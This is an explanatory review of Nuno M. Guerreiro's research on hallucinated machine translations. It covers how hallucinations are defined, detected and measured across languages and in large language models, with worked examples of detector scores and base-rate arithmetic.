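# What Nuno M. Guerreiro's hallucination research implies for the reliability of LLM-generated text

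## What a hallucinated translation is and how detectors are judged

Neural machine translation systems are networks that learn to translate by training on large collections of sentences paired with their translations. Most of their mistakes are local, such as a wrong word or a dropped clause. Occasionally, though, a system produces a sentence almost unrelated to the one it received, which researchers call a hallucination. The word is now also the usual term for false statements by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

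Guerreiro studied hallucinated translations as a doctoral student under André Martins at Instituto Superior Técnico and the Instituto de Telecomunicações in Lisbon. Guerreiro joined the translation company Unbabel as a research scientist in July 2023, and by February 2026 was working on safety classifiers for mental health conversations at Sword Health, a digital health company.

Four of Guerreiro's joint studies bear on how far people can rely on generated text. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched the ordinary output of a German–English system for hallucinations and compared ways of finding them. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), with Duarte Alves, Jonas Waldendorf and colleagues, extended the search to more than 100 language pairs and to LLMs. *xCOMET* (2024), with Ricardo Rei and colleagues, introduced a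 trained metric that marks the faulty words in a translation. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, trained small classifiers to flag chat messages that signal a risk of suicide or violence. None of the four offers a general theory of when LLM text is reliable, so any conclusion about that is an inference and depends on what exactly the researchers counted.

### Detachment from the source

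In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Guerreiro and colleagues also defined hallucinations by their detachment from the source, then sorted them by what the output looks like.

An oscillatory hallucination is a translation that wrongly repeats words or phrases. In one example, the German source means that people speak of "Aporie" when the underlying rules make a compromise impossible, but the system translated it as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

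A detached hallucination is a fluent translation that has lost all or most of the source's content. A German sentence complaining that bus and underground tickets cost too much ("Tickets für Busse und die U-Bahn ist zu teuer"), above all in Stockholm, was translated as a remark that "the hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm". This counts as strongly detached because only the city is preserved. The paper's example of full detachment is a line inviting guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and breathe deeply ("tief durchatmen, staunen"), which became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The system gave the same English sentence for a German one about mobile phones that can do everything except the laundry and the vacuuming.

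Earlier researchers had assumed that fluent hallucinations bear no relation to the source. Guerreiro and colleagues found that many keep a fragment of it, so they graded hallucinations by severity. Two professional translators labelled the same 400 outputs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment. Translators must judge how much of the source a terrible translation has to keep before it no longer counts as a hallucination, so any count of hallucinations is somewhat uncertain. The translators also judged only the text. Guerreiro and colleagues did not measure whether the network had used the source internally when it produced these sentences.

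Omissions fall outside the taxonomy, although some earlier work had included them. Mistranslated names and dates are also excluded, because the system has tried to translate part of the source and got it wrong rather than losing the source altogether. Guerreiro and colleagues grant that such errors are critical in commercial systems, and a system with a very low hallucination rate may still make many mistranslations of that kind. A wrong dose in a translated medicine leaflet could do more harm than a stray sentence about hotel staff, which a reader would probably notice.

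Other authors define hallucination differently, even when they cite this taxonomy. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on Sinhala–English translation, borrows the grades of detachment but counts swapped names and distorted numbers as strong detachment. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) studies general-purpose LLMs and also counts wrong-language output and refusals to translate as hallucinations. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) prefers "overgeneration" as a more generic term for what LLMs add. Hallucination rates from these papers are therefore not comparable with Guerreiro's.

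### Unfaithful and untrue

The gap between translation and chatbots is wider than any of these differences. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with the source a system received, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. If a German article claims that the Danube flows through Madrid, a good translation repeats the mistake and is faithful. If the system instead produces a sentence about Vienna, that is a hallucinated translation, even if the sentence is true.

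A summary can be unfaithful to its source even when the information it adds is true. Ji and colleagues give the example of an article on the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine, and a summary stating that China had already begun clinical trials. That claim may be correct, but the article neither supports nor contradicts it.

Ji and colleagues note that in open question answering, the "source" is world knowledge. Someone who reads both languages can tell whether a translation is detached from its source by comparing two sentences, but someone who asks a chatbot what year a law took effect has nothing to check the answer against unless the system has also retrieved a document. A false answer here is a factual error, and it can be wrong by a single digit and look just like a correct one.

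*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* describes hallucinations as substantially rarer in translation than in summarisation or question answering, possibly because translation is a more closed-ended task. Detecting rare translations that are grossly detached from the source is therefore quite different from detecting factual errors.

### Provoked and natural hallucinations

Hallucinated translations were hard to study because they are rare, so early researchers induced them deliberately. Agarwal and colleagues devised a method for doing this, and Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) used a variant in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They took a German sentence that their system could translate at least passably, put one common word in front of it, and translated it again. If the new translation had almost no overlap with the old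 one, they recorded a hallucination under perturbation. They tried 30 such words on each sentence. Of the 100 training sentences that the system had memorised most strongly, 51 produced a hallucination at least once, compared with one of 100 random training sentences.

They also added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs, in which the English had nothing to do with the German, to the 160,000 pairs in the training data. When every added pair was different, the system hallucinated on 7 of 21 probe sentences, while a system trained on the original data hallucinated on none. In another version, the added pairs consisted of the 21 probe sentences, each repeated a thousand times with a different English sentence every time. That system gave oscillatory output for 16 of the 21.

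Raunak and colleagues called these hallucinations "natural" because nobody had altered the input. Guerreiro and colleagues also required that the training data contain no artificial noise.

The experiments are good evidence about causes because they link particular kinds of bad data to particular kinds of bad output. They give much less reason to trust a detector, since artificial errors may not resemble natural ones and a detector may learn features that only the artificial ones have. One earlier team had trained a model to spot replaced words in otherwise good translations. Real hallucinations often lose the meaning of the entire source sentence, and when Guerreiro and colleagues ran the model on ordinary output, most of the translations it flagged were correct.

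A cut-off that is useful for one kind of text can also fail on another. Researchers working on text from unfamiliar domains, where systems make more errors, had flagged any translation that scored below 1% on chrF2, a measure of character overlap with a human translation. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied this rule to 1.3 million translations of clean text in a familiar domain, it flagged two. Their translators found 294 hallucinations in a sample of 3,415 from the same set.

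### Why averages hide them

Developers usually compare translation systems by their average quality score over a test set, which is close to useless for detecting rare but severe errors. If 9,999 translations score 85 out of 100 and one hallucination scores zero, the average is 84.9915, less than a hundredth of a point below 85. Two systems normally differ by far more than that, so the score would not reveal the hallucination even if it replaced a warning about a drug interaction.

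The spoiled systems that Raunak and colleagues built show something similar. On BLEU, a standard 0–100 score of word overlap with human translations, their original system scored 33.65 on the test set. The system trained with 21,000 different mismatched pairs scored 33.75, although it hallucinated on a third of the probes. The probes came from a different collection of text than the test set, so averaging may not be the only reason the score didn't reflect the hallucinations. Still, the result shows that a good average on familiar sentences doesn't rule out hallucinations on others. Ji and colleagues also report earlier findings that hallucinations don't affect BLEU.

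### Recall, precision and the base rate

A detector scores each output separately, and its operator picks the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a service produces 100,000 translations, of which 100 are hallucinated. The base rate, the share of translations that are hallucinated, is 0.1%. The detector flags 80 of the 100 hallucinations, so its recall is 80%. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900 translations, a false positive rate of 1%.

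At those rates, the operator gets 1,079 alarms, of which only 80 are real. Precision, the share of flagged items that are true cases, is about 7%. Suppose the same detector, with both rates unchanged, is run on a test set of 1,000 translations in which researchers have provoked 500 hallucinations.

| Invented example | Ordinary output | Provoked test set |
|---|---|---|
| Translations checked | 100,000 | 1,000 |
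| Hallucinated | 100 | 500 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Hallucinations flagged (recall 80%) | 80 | 400 |
| Harmless translations flagged (false positive rate 1%) | 999 | 5 |
| Precision | 7% | 99% |

The detector has not changed at all. The relation behind the table is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

When hallucinations are very rare, false alarms far outnumber correct detections, so precision is low. This is another reason to distrust results on provoked hallucinations, besides the doubt about whether a detector would keep its recall when the errors look different.

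AUROC is a common summary score that does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucination above a random harmless translation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With an AUROC of 0.98, on average 2% of harmless translations rank above a given hallucination, which is about 2,000 translations in the invented service. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to an operator's workload.

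AUROC also doesn't show how many extra false alarms an operator must accept to catch the last few hallucinations. Suppose that raising recall in the example from 80% to 95% means lowering the threshold until 5% of harmless translations trigger an alarm. The operator catches 15 more hallucinations but gets almost 4,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss would do, and for a suicidal message it may well be. Farinhas and colleagues therefore report false positive rates at high recall alongside AUROC. In their test set, 3.7% of user messages were unsafe. The rate among real users could be quite different, because the messages were written by psychologists playing patients, who were instructed to produce both low-risk and high-risk conversations.

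The same arithmetic applies to a follow-up that Guerreiro co-authored. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity (recall) of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85, or a false positive rate of 15%. Psychologists had judged 499 of the study's 662 simulated conversations unsafe. If only one conversation in a hundred were unsafe, those rates would produce about sixteen false alarms for every true one, though safe conversations in everyday use may be easier to identify as safe than those in the study.

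## Searching 1.3 million German–English translations for hallucinations

Guerreiro and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current translation systems and LLMs. It has about 77 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and training took less than 30 hours on one graphics processor. The team trained it on a random two thirds of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs from the 2018 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, and kept the rest for the search.

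In some of the remaining pairs, the English didn't match the German. Several detectors compare a system's output with that English, so a mismatch can make a good translation look terrible. An automatic filter removed the suspect pairs, leaving about 1.3 million.

### Choosing what the translators would read

There were too many translations to read them all, so the team used ten candidate detectors to choose a sample. For each detector, they took the 250 translations it scored worst, then sampled 250 more from its worst 0.4% (about 5,000 translations). The second batch showed how a detector behaved beyond its most extreme scores. Two of the ten detectors give only a yes or a no, and they flagged few translations. The full sample had 3,415 translations.

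The two professional translators had passed a test and attended three one-hour tutorials. They marked each translation as correct or incorrect, then answered yes-or-no questions about what was wrong with the incorrect ones. Their agreement on whether a translation was correct was 0.62, lower than their agreement on full detachment or oscillation.

| Translators' verdict | Translations | Share of sample |
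|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 60% |
| Other errors | 1,073 | 31% |
| Hallucinations | 294 | 9% |
| – fully detached | 118 | |
| – strongly detached | 90 | |
| – oscillatory | 86 | |

So most of the translations the detectors flagged were fine. The count of 294 is also slightly uncertain. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) reused the same data in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* and reported 323 hallucinations and 1,044 other errors. Both sets of counts add up to 1,367 bad translations, so the two papers seem to disagree about how to classify 29 of them.

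The 294 hallucinations found make up about 0.02% of the 1.3 million translations, or one in every 4,400. This is a lower bound because the translators never saw most of the translations in each detector's worst 0.4%, and nobody sampled those that all ten detectors had scored as normal. Earlier studies of text from familiar domains had reported rates of 0.2% to 2%, though with noisier data or weaker systems, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected their own rate to fall at the low end of that range. At a rate of 0.2%, the set would contain 2,600 hallucinations, and the translators would have seen about one in nine of them.

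### Confidence as a detector

A translation network produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sequence log-probability is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens it actually produced:

(1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x, θ), summed over k = 1 to L

Here L is the number of tokens in the translation, yₖ is the token at position k, x is the source sentence and θ is the network's parameters. Suppose the tokens in a hypothetical four-token output have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22, −0.11 and −0.36, which average about −0.20. If a second output has probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the logarithms average about −1.11. A score of zero would mean complete certainty, so the second output is the suspicious one. Dividing by L keeps long sentences from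 looking doubtful just for being long.

The model produces the log-probability score as it translates, so getting it takes almost no extra computation. It was the best of the detectors that work without a human translation, and about as good as COMET, a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings. COMET compares the output with a human reference translation, which a service translating a new sentence doesn't have. Dale and colleagues later reported an AUROC of 0.830 for log-probability and 0.834 for COMET.

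### Detectors that failed

Several of the detectors that did worse than log-probability had been designed specifically for hallucinations. Attention weights control how strongly a translation network draws on each source token while it produces the next output token. Guerreiro and colleagues found that almost all the translations with most of the weight on the marker at the end of the source sentence, which has no content, were correct. Researchers had believed that this pattern was typical of hallucinations. A related measure, the share of source words that receive very little attention, came second to log-probability, but log-probability also caught nearly every hallucination that this measure caught.

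Another detector looks for repetition. It flags a poor-quality translation if its most repeated four-token phrase occurs at least two more times than any four-token phrase does in the source. All 32 translations it flagged were oscillatory hallucinations, but the sample contained 86, so its recall was only 37%. Looking for identical translations of different source sentences worked badly. Of the 47 translations that method flagged, 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct.

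COMET-QE's failure was more surprising. It is a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, and it was then the leading metric of its kind. It found ordinary errors as well as COMET did and was good at detecting oscillatory hallucinations, but it missed nearly all the fully detached ones. It could give a passable score to a fluent English sentence about friendly hotel staff, whatever the German was about.

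A common way to reduce false alarms is to keep only the flagged translations that a quality metric also scores badly. Using COMET-QE as this second check discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had caught.

The likely cause is that quality metrics are trained mostly on ratings of decent translations, with few terrible ones included. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for this. COMET-QE had an AUROC of 0.70 on the benchmark, while its successor CometKiwi, whose training data included many hallucinations, reached 0.87. Trained metrics have kept improving since, and the largest version of *xCOMET* exceeds 0.95 on fully detached hallucinations.

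### Rewriting flagged translations

Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to repair hallucinations, with a method they named DeHallucinator. It has three steps:

1. Flag translations with low sequence log-probability.
2. Translate each flagged sentence ten more times with dropout switched on.
3. Score the ten alternatives with COMET-QE and keep the best.

Dropout randomly disables some of a network's units, 30% in this system. Engineers normally use it only in training, to stop a network from depending too heavily on any one unit. With dropout left on during translation, each of the ten runs uses a slightly different network, so the translations differ somewhat.

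COMET-QE failed as a detector, but it did slightly better than log-probability at picking the best of ten translations of one sentence. That task is probably easier than ranking translations of thousands of different sentences.

The team tried this on 200 flagged translations, and annotators judged the results under the same guidelines. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by two-thirds. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. The Stockholm hotel sentence became "Buses and metro tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm." The German sentence about mobile phones, which had also been translated as a sentence about friendly hotel staff, now had a translation that was clumsy but recognizably about phones. It said they can do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing".

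Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep defect in the model. If a small random disturbance is enough to produce a good translation, the network must be capable of one. This fits their finding that disagreement among the dropout translations detected hallucinations fairly well, and much better than it detected milder errors.

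Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. The 118 cases contained only 44 different English sentences. Four of these were exact copies of sentences in the training data, and the rest contained long stretches that occur there often. The network is likely to repeat phrases it has learned so thoroughly even with some units disabled, so "bad luck" is a poor description of these cases.

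The "bad luck" reading is also limited because all 200 translations were in the experiment for their low probability under the network. The method would never have flagged a hallucination that had high probability, and the ten alternatives might well have repeated it.

Dale and colleagues repeated the rewriting step on 200 source sentences, 55% of which had originally produced hallucinations, and had three annotators judge the results. Hallucinations fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 with each of three scoring methods, so the repair doesn't depend on COMET-QE. The study isn't a fully independent check, though, because it used the same translation system and benchmark, and Elena Voita co-authored both papers.

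### Comparing attention with that of good translations

The failure of the end-marker test showed only that researchers had been looking for the wrong pattern in attention. In the optimal transport study, Guerreiro and colleagues instead measured how far a translation's attention is from normal. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, measures the difference between two distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if they were piles of earth.

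The detector averages the attention that each source token receives over the whole translation, then measures how far these averages are from perfectly even attention. Suppose a source sentence has four tokens, with average weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Even attention would be 0.25 each. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.60. Weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 would give a distance of only 0.10. The detector treats a translation as a likely hallucination if its distance is greater than that of 99.9% of good translations.

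Otherwise, the method makes a second comparison, with up to 1,000 good translations of similar length. This time the distance also depends on how far along the sentence the attention would have to move to match. The score is the average distance to the four closest matches. The method needs no human labels of hallucinations, but it does need attention records from good translations.

The study compared it with log-probability and with LaBSE, a separate model that represents sentences as vectors and scores how close the source and translation are in meaning.

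| Detector | AUROC, all | False positive rate at 90% recall | AUROC, fully detached | AUROC, strongly detached | AUROC, oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.834 | 59.0% | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Optimal transport | 0.872 | 47.6% | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 26.9% | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

The optimal transport detector's advantage over log-probability comes almost entirely from oscillatory hallucinations. On strongly detached ones it is slightly worse.

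An operator using log-probability to catch 90% of the 294 hallucinations would also flag about 1,840 of the other 3,121 translations, so only one in eight flagged translations would be a hallucination. Many of the rest would be ordinary errors that are worth catching anyway. COMET-QE, which appeared to fail, does no worse than log-probability at the same recall, with a false positive rate of 57%. Log-probability does better at stricter thresholds because it easily detects fully detached hallucinations. It can catch 90% of those with a false positive rate of 4.6%, but the rate is 73% when it catches the same share of oscillatory ones.

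Attention weights are only an indirect sign of whether a network used the source. Dale and colleagues tested a more direct measure, ALTI+, which estimates how much of each output token came from the source and how much from the preceding output. Its AUROC for detecting fully detached hallucinations was 0.987. At 90% recall, 67% of the translations it flagged were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. This suggests that the fully detached translations drew little on the German source, a question the original study had left open.

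### How far the result on confidence holds

The benchmark contains only hallucinations that at least one of the ten original detectors had given a bad score. It probably lacks fluent hallucinations with normal confidence and attention, and missing these does not lower any detector's measured recall. A recall of 90% therefore means 90% of the hallucinations that these methods could find together. The selection also makes the detectors look worse, because the sample is full of their false alarms. Log-probability would flag much less than 59% of translations in ordinary use.

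The other obvious weakness is that all the evidence so far comes from one small model and one language pair. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) used professional translators to annotate output in 18 translation directions from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, a multilingual system. Log-probability was the most stable detector of hallucinations on average. The optimal transport detector was close to chance, although the team could reproduce its good results on the original German–English data. The finding that model confidence helps detect hallucinations therefore held for a different model and more languages, but the optimal transport detector's apparent advantage over it did not.

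The scoring method still makes some silly mistakes. In *HalOmi*'s English–Spanish examples, the one-word sentence "Kemet." is correctly left unchanged but scores −2.76, presumably because the word is rare. An invented Spanish question, given as the translation of "Oh", scores −2.18 and so looks less suspicious than the correct translation.

An appendix to the optimal transport study reports a worse result. Guerreiro and colleagues tested log-probability on Romanian–English and Nepali–English translations, counting a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three annotators had given it 1 out of 100. The AUROC was 0.92 for Romanian and 0.26 for Nepali. A score below 0.5 means the system was typically more confident in its hallucinations than in its other translations. The Nepali figure is imprecise because there were only 30 hallucinations. Almost all of them were oscillatory, while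 almost all the Romanian ones were fully detached. This probably explains the low Nepali score, because once a network starts repeating a phrase, the next repetition is easy to predict and gets a high probability.

*HalOmi* could easily have missed this problem because Dale and colleagues ran NLLB with a standard setting that prevents it from repeating any four-token sequence, which would suppress many oscillatory hallucinations. In this research, low confidence is good evidence of a hallucination, but high confidence is not good evidence that a translation is sound, especially when the text repeats itself. None of these tests covered general LLM-generated text.

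### Combining detectors

Different detectors miss different hallucinations, so it makes sense to use several. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024), which Guerreiro co-authored, combines them with a method called STARE. It uses each detector's lowest and highest scores on a reference set to put all the scores on a common scale, then combines them in a weighted sum. About 1,000 reference translations are enough, and they need no labels.

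On the German–English benchmark, combining all six available detectors gave an AUROC of 0.941 and a false positive rate of 17.1% at 90% recall. LaBSE, the best single detector, had 0.917 and 26.9%. In a sample of this size, the combination would raise about 530 false alarms, compared with 840 for LaBSE. Combining only the three detectors that need no outside model gave 0.891 and 42.5%, better than any of the three alone but well short of LaBSE.

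The gain was smaller on ten translation directions from *HalOmi*. The full combination had the best AUROC, 0.912 against 0.888 for LaBSE and 0.867 for log-probability. But at 90% recall, its false positive rate was 28.85%, compared with 28.86% for log-probability alone, so the extra detectors gave almost no benefit at that recall level.

In *Fact over Fiction*, the Sinhala–English study, the best combination of methods gave log-probability zero weight and relied almost entirely on a trained detector. But that detector had learned from artificial errors, and the test used more errors of the same kind, so the comparison strongly favoured it. On real output from eight translation systems, the detector's flags were only weakly linked to low confidence in the strongest systems. Nobody checked the flags by hand, so this could mean that good systems make their remaining errors with high confidence,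 or that many of the flags were false alarms.

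## How frequency and confidence change across languages and in large language models

The German–English system that hallucinated about once in every 4,400 translations was trained on nearly four million sentence pairs. Most languages have far less translated text. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro's team tested 64 translation directions into and out of English, 25 that don't involve English, and 18 for medical text.

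The main systems were three versions of M2M-100, Meta's translation model for 100 languages. They have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters, and Meta trained all three on the same 7.5 billion sentence pairs. A fourth system, SMaLL100, has 330 million parameters. Its developers trained it to imitate the largest M2M-100 model, a technique called distillation.

There was too much output for human annotators to read, so the team counted hallucinations automatically. They identified detached translations with ALTI+, which measures how much the source contributes to each output token, and oscillatory ones by counting repeated phrases. They set both tests to produce few false positives. The repetition test had caught only 37% of the oscillatory hallucinations in the German–English sample, so the multilingual rates are probably too low.

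### Rates by language

The table shows the preprint's figures for the average share of translations into and out of English that the detectors flagged. The published version also reports rates above 10% for all three M2M models in low-resource languages, which have little training data for translation.

| System | Low-resource, mean | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, mean | High-resource, mean |
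|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million | 15.20% | 2.86% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 1.42% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.22% | 2.19% | 0.034% | 0.000% |
| SMaLL100 | 2.35% | 0.57% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

The means are far above the medians because a few directions have very high hallucination rates. The largest model's median across the 16 low-resource directions is 2.19%, so eight of them have rates no higher than that. For the mean to reach 11.22%, the other eight must average at least 20%. The 11% mean therefore tells a user of one of these languages little, since the actual rate for that language could easily be 1% or 30%.

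The largest model may still hallucinate in high-resource languages, despite the zero in that column. The test set has about 2,000 sentences per direction, or 20,000 translations over ten directions, so SMaLL100's rate of 0.005% corresponds to a single hallucination.

Larger M2M models hallucinated less overall, but only because they did better when translating out of English. The average rate in that direction fell from 6.2% for the smallest model to 3.2% for the largest, while the rate for translations into English rose from 1.8% to 2.5%. The worst results came from language pairs that did not include English and had little or no training data of their own. The 1.2-billion-parameter model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu.

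Medical text did not lead to more hallucinations than Wikipedia text. In low-resource translation directions, the largest model's hallucination rate was 0.6% on COVID-19 material and 1.0% on Wikipedia sentences in the same languages. The team suspects the huge training set already contained plenty of medical language. These rates don't cover wrong doses or drug names.

More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil also contained words from a list of toxic terms. Several models produced the same toxic sentences for many different source sentences, and the team found exact copies among the translations in the training data. SMaLL100 had learned some of them from the larger model it imitated. Making the model bigger did not reliably remove them, so developers would have to clean the data.

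Commercial systems for major languages are at the other extreme. In *SALTED*, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) ran 100,000 English sentences through three companies' English–German systems and found five hallucinations from Microsoft's and none from Google's or Amazon's. In one, an English fragment about a sports team called the Cougars came out as the German headings for the links and references on a Wikipedia page. Five is a minimum, because the detector flagged only extreme repetition and outputs that recurred for at least five different source sentences. The study's detectors also found 318 errors of other kinds in the output of Google's system, such as changed numbers and units or missing content.

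### When a second system helps

If a system hallucinates, an operator could send the same sentence to another system. The team first tried this with other models in the M2M family, which often fixed oscillatory hallucinations but fixed far fewer detached ones. This fits the earlier finding that fully detached hallucinations tend to repeat phrases from the training data. Models that learned from the same bad sentence pairs are likely to fail on the same inputs, so switching between them helps little.

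SMaLL100 was a partial exception. When used in place of the other M2M models, it corrected detached hallucinations more often than oscillatory ones. It was trained on an equal number of sentence pairs for every translation direction, and the part of its network that produces the translation has three layers instead of twelve. The team thinks this smaller component makes the model rely more on the source text.

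Substitutes from outside the model family did better. The GPT models and NLLB, a translation system with different training data, both greatly improved the average quality of the hallucinated translations, and oscillation almost disappeared. NLLB was generally better than the GPT models for low- and mid-resource languages. The evidence on detached hallucinations is weaker because the team judged these substitutes by an average quality score, which can be high even if a few severe errors remain.

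### What the GPT tests measured

The study doesn't give a natural hallucination rate for ChatGPT or GPT-4. The ALTI+ detector needs access to a network's internal calculations, which OpenAI does not provide, and the team thought using a different detector would make the comparison misleading.

Guerreiro and his colleagues tested the GPT models on altered inputs. They took sentences that every system had translated at least passably, kept the best-translated fifth, and added spelling mistakes, odd capitals or extra words. In the published version of the paper, they also used speech recognition errors. They counted a translation as a hallucination if these changes made its quality collapse. Annotators checked 223 of the flagged translations and confirmed that 87% were detached from the source.

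In the preprint, ChatGPT failed on 0.18% of altered sentences in mid-resource languages, compared with 0.02% for the largest M2M model. In low-resource languages, ChatGPT failed less often than the M2M model, on 0.06% of sentences compared with 0.30%. The team later added GPT-4, which had no failures on a set of newer test sentences.

The GPT models failed differently, often answering in the wrong language, adding text or not translating at all. In one case, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't translate a sentence into Vietnamese because it was in English. Asking again fixed almost all of these failures, and the team suggested that they may be due to "bad luck" during generation, as in the German–English study. But the test included only sentences that the models could already translate in their original form, so it's not very surprising that another attempt usually worked. The result is therefore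 weak evidence about sentences that a model can't translate.

### Translation by LLMs since 2023

LLMs also have more text to draw on than conventional translation systems, because a prompt may contain instructions and example translations as well as the source sentence. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) gave 7-billion-parameter models five example translations before each source sentence, then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output.

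In one case, the source contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example, and the model had copied that example's translation. For Tower, an LLM adapted for translation, a low source contribution detected fully detached hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.97 from German to English and 0.89 from English to Russian. For Llama 2, the general-purpose model that Tower is based on, the AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Tower's hallucinations were mostly copied examples, unlike Llama 2's. The labels came from another LLM instead of human annotators. The method seems good at detecting one kind of failure, but there's little reason to expect it to work on all LLM translations.

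More recent work suggests that LLMs still hallucinate often in languages with little data. For *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators read five LLMs' translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language. They found hallucinated or inconsistent content in about 15–17% of translations with ordinary prompts, and in about 13–14% when the prompt included guidance on the dialect. That category is broader than detachment, so these figures aren't comparable with the M2M rates. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that hallucinations were common in LLM translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, and some were racist, sexist or violent.

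In better-resourced languages, the additions can be much harder to spot. In an example from *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, the English phrase "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became North Korea's programme in Dutch. The translation is fluent and may be right about the country, but the source doesn't name one. The researchers looked for such additions by matching words between source and translation and flagging any two neighbouring words without a match. On 197 English–Italian translations, this method found 17 of 22 additions but also raised 59 false alarms. Three of those were good translations in which the model had expanded the text to make it clearer for Italian readers. In separate output from newer LLMs, the method also flagged "New South Wales" as a translation of "NSW", although the expansion adds nothing false.

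### How often LLMs get facts wrong

Hallucinated translations are rare in major languages, but factual errors are not. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four open models for simple facts in five languages. The largest, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, named the correct capital 86% of the time in English, about 37% in Bengali and about 31% in Urdu. It sometimes failed in one language to produce a fact it had produced in others. For example, it correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi.

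*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) measured whether a model's answers stay faithful to a text it is given, which is closer to what hallucinated translation involves. Its detectors found at least one unsupported passage in up to 60% of answers from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the worst result in Icelandic. Larger models generally did better. The detectors were trained on artificial errors, so the exact rates are uncertain.

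None of these models is close to the strongest systems of late 2026, so these rates shouldn't be applied to those systems. As in translation, the models make more errors in languages with less training data. But the 14% error rate in English is hundreds of times the hallucination rate in German–English translation.

### Many wordings or many answers

Sequence log-probability, a model's average confidence in the tokens of its output, is harder to interpret in question answering than in translation. The same answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. "Mertzon", "It's Mertzon" and "The county seat is Mertzon" may each have a low probability even when their combined probability is high. Translation has this problem too, but the source sentence limits the range of good translations.

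In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy as a way around it. As Datta and colleagues apply the method, it has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to vary.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the groups.

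The formula is

H = −Σ P(Cₖ) log P(Cₖ), summed over all groups,

where P(Cₖ) is the total probability of group k. Suppose the three Mertzon answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and "Albemarle" has 0.1. Treating all four as different answers gives an entropy of 1.28 (with natural logarithms). Grouping them by meaning leaves two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. If the four answers had named four different towns, it would have stayed at 1.28, which is a good reason to distrust the model.

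SelfCheckGPT, another sampling method, checks whether a model's main answer agrees with its other answers. Sampling is useful for closed models that don't reveal token probabilities, because an operator can count how often each meaning comes up. It requires several answers per question, though, and assumes that a model's answers will vary when it lacks the relevant information. That assumption fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which produces an entropy of zero.

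### Tests of confidence on factual errors

Datta and colleagues found that small classifiers that use the LLM's internal activity did better than both sampling methods in every language. On the question about capitals, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.80 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama in English and about 0.69 in Bengali, a modest drop given that the model's accuracy fell by more than half. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they were trained on answers labelled right or wrong and the sampling methods weren't.

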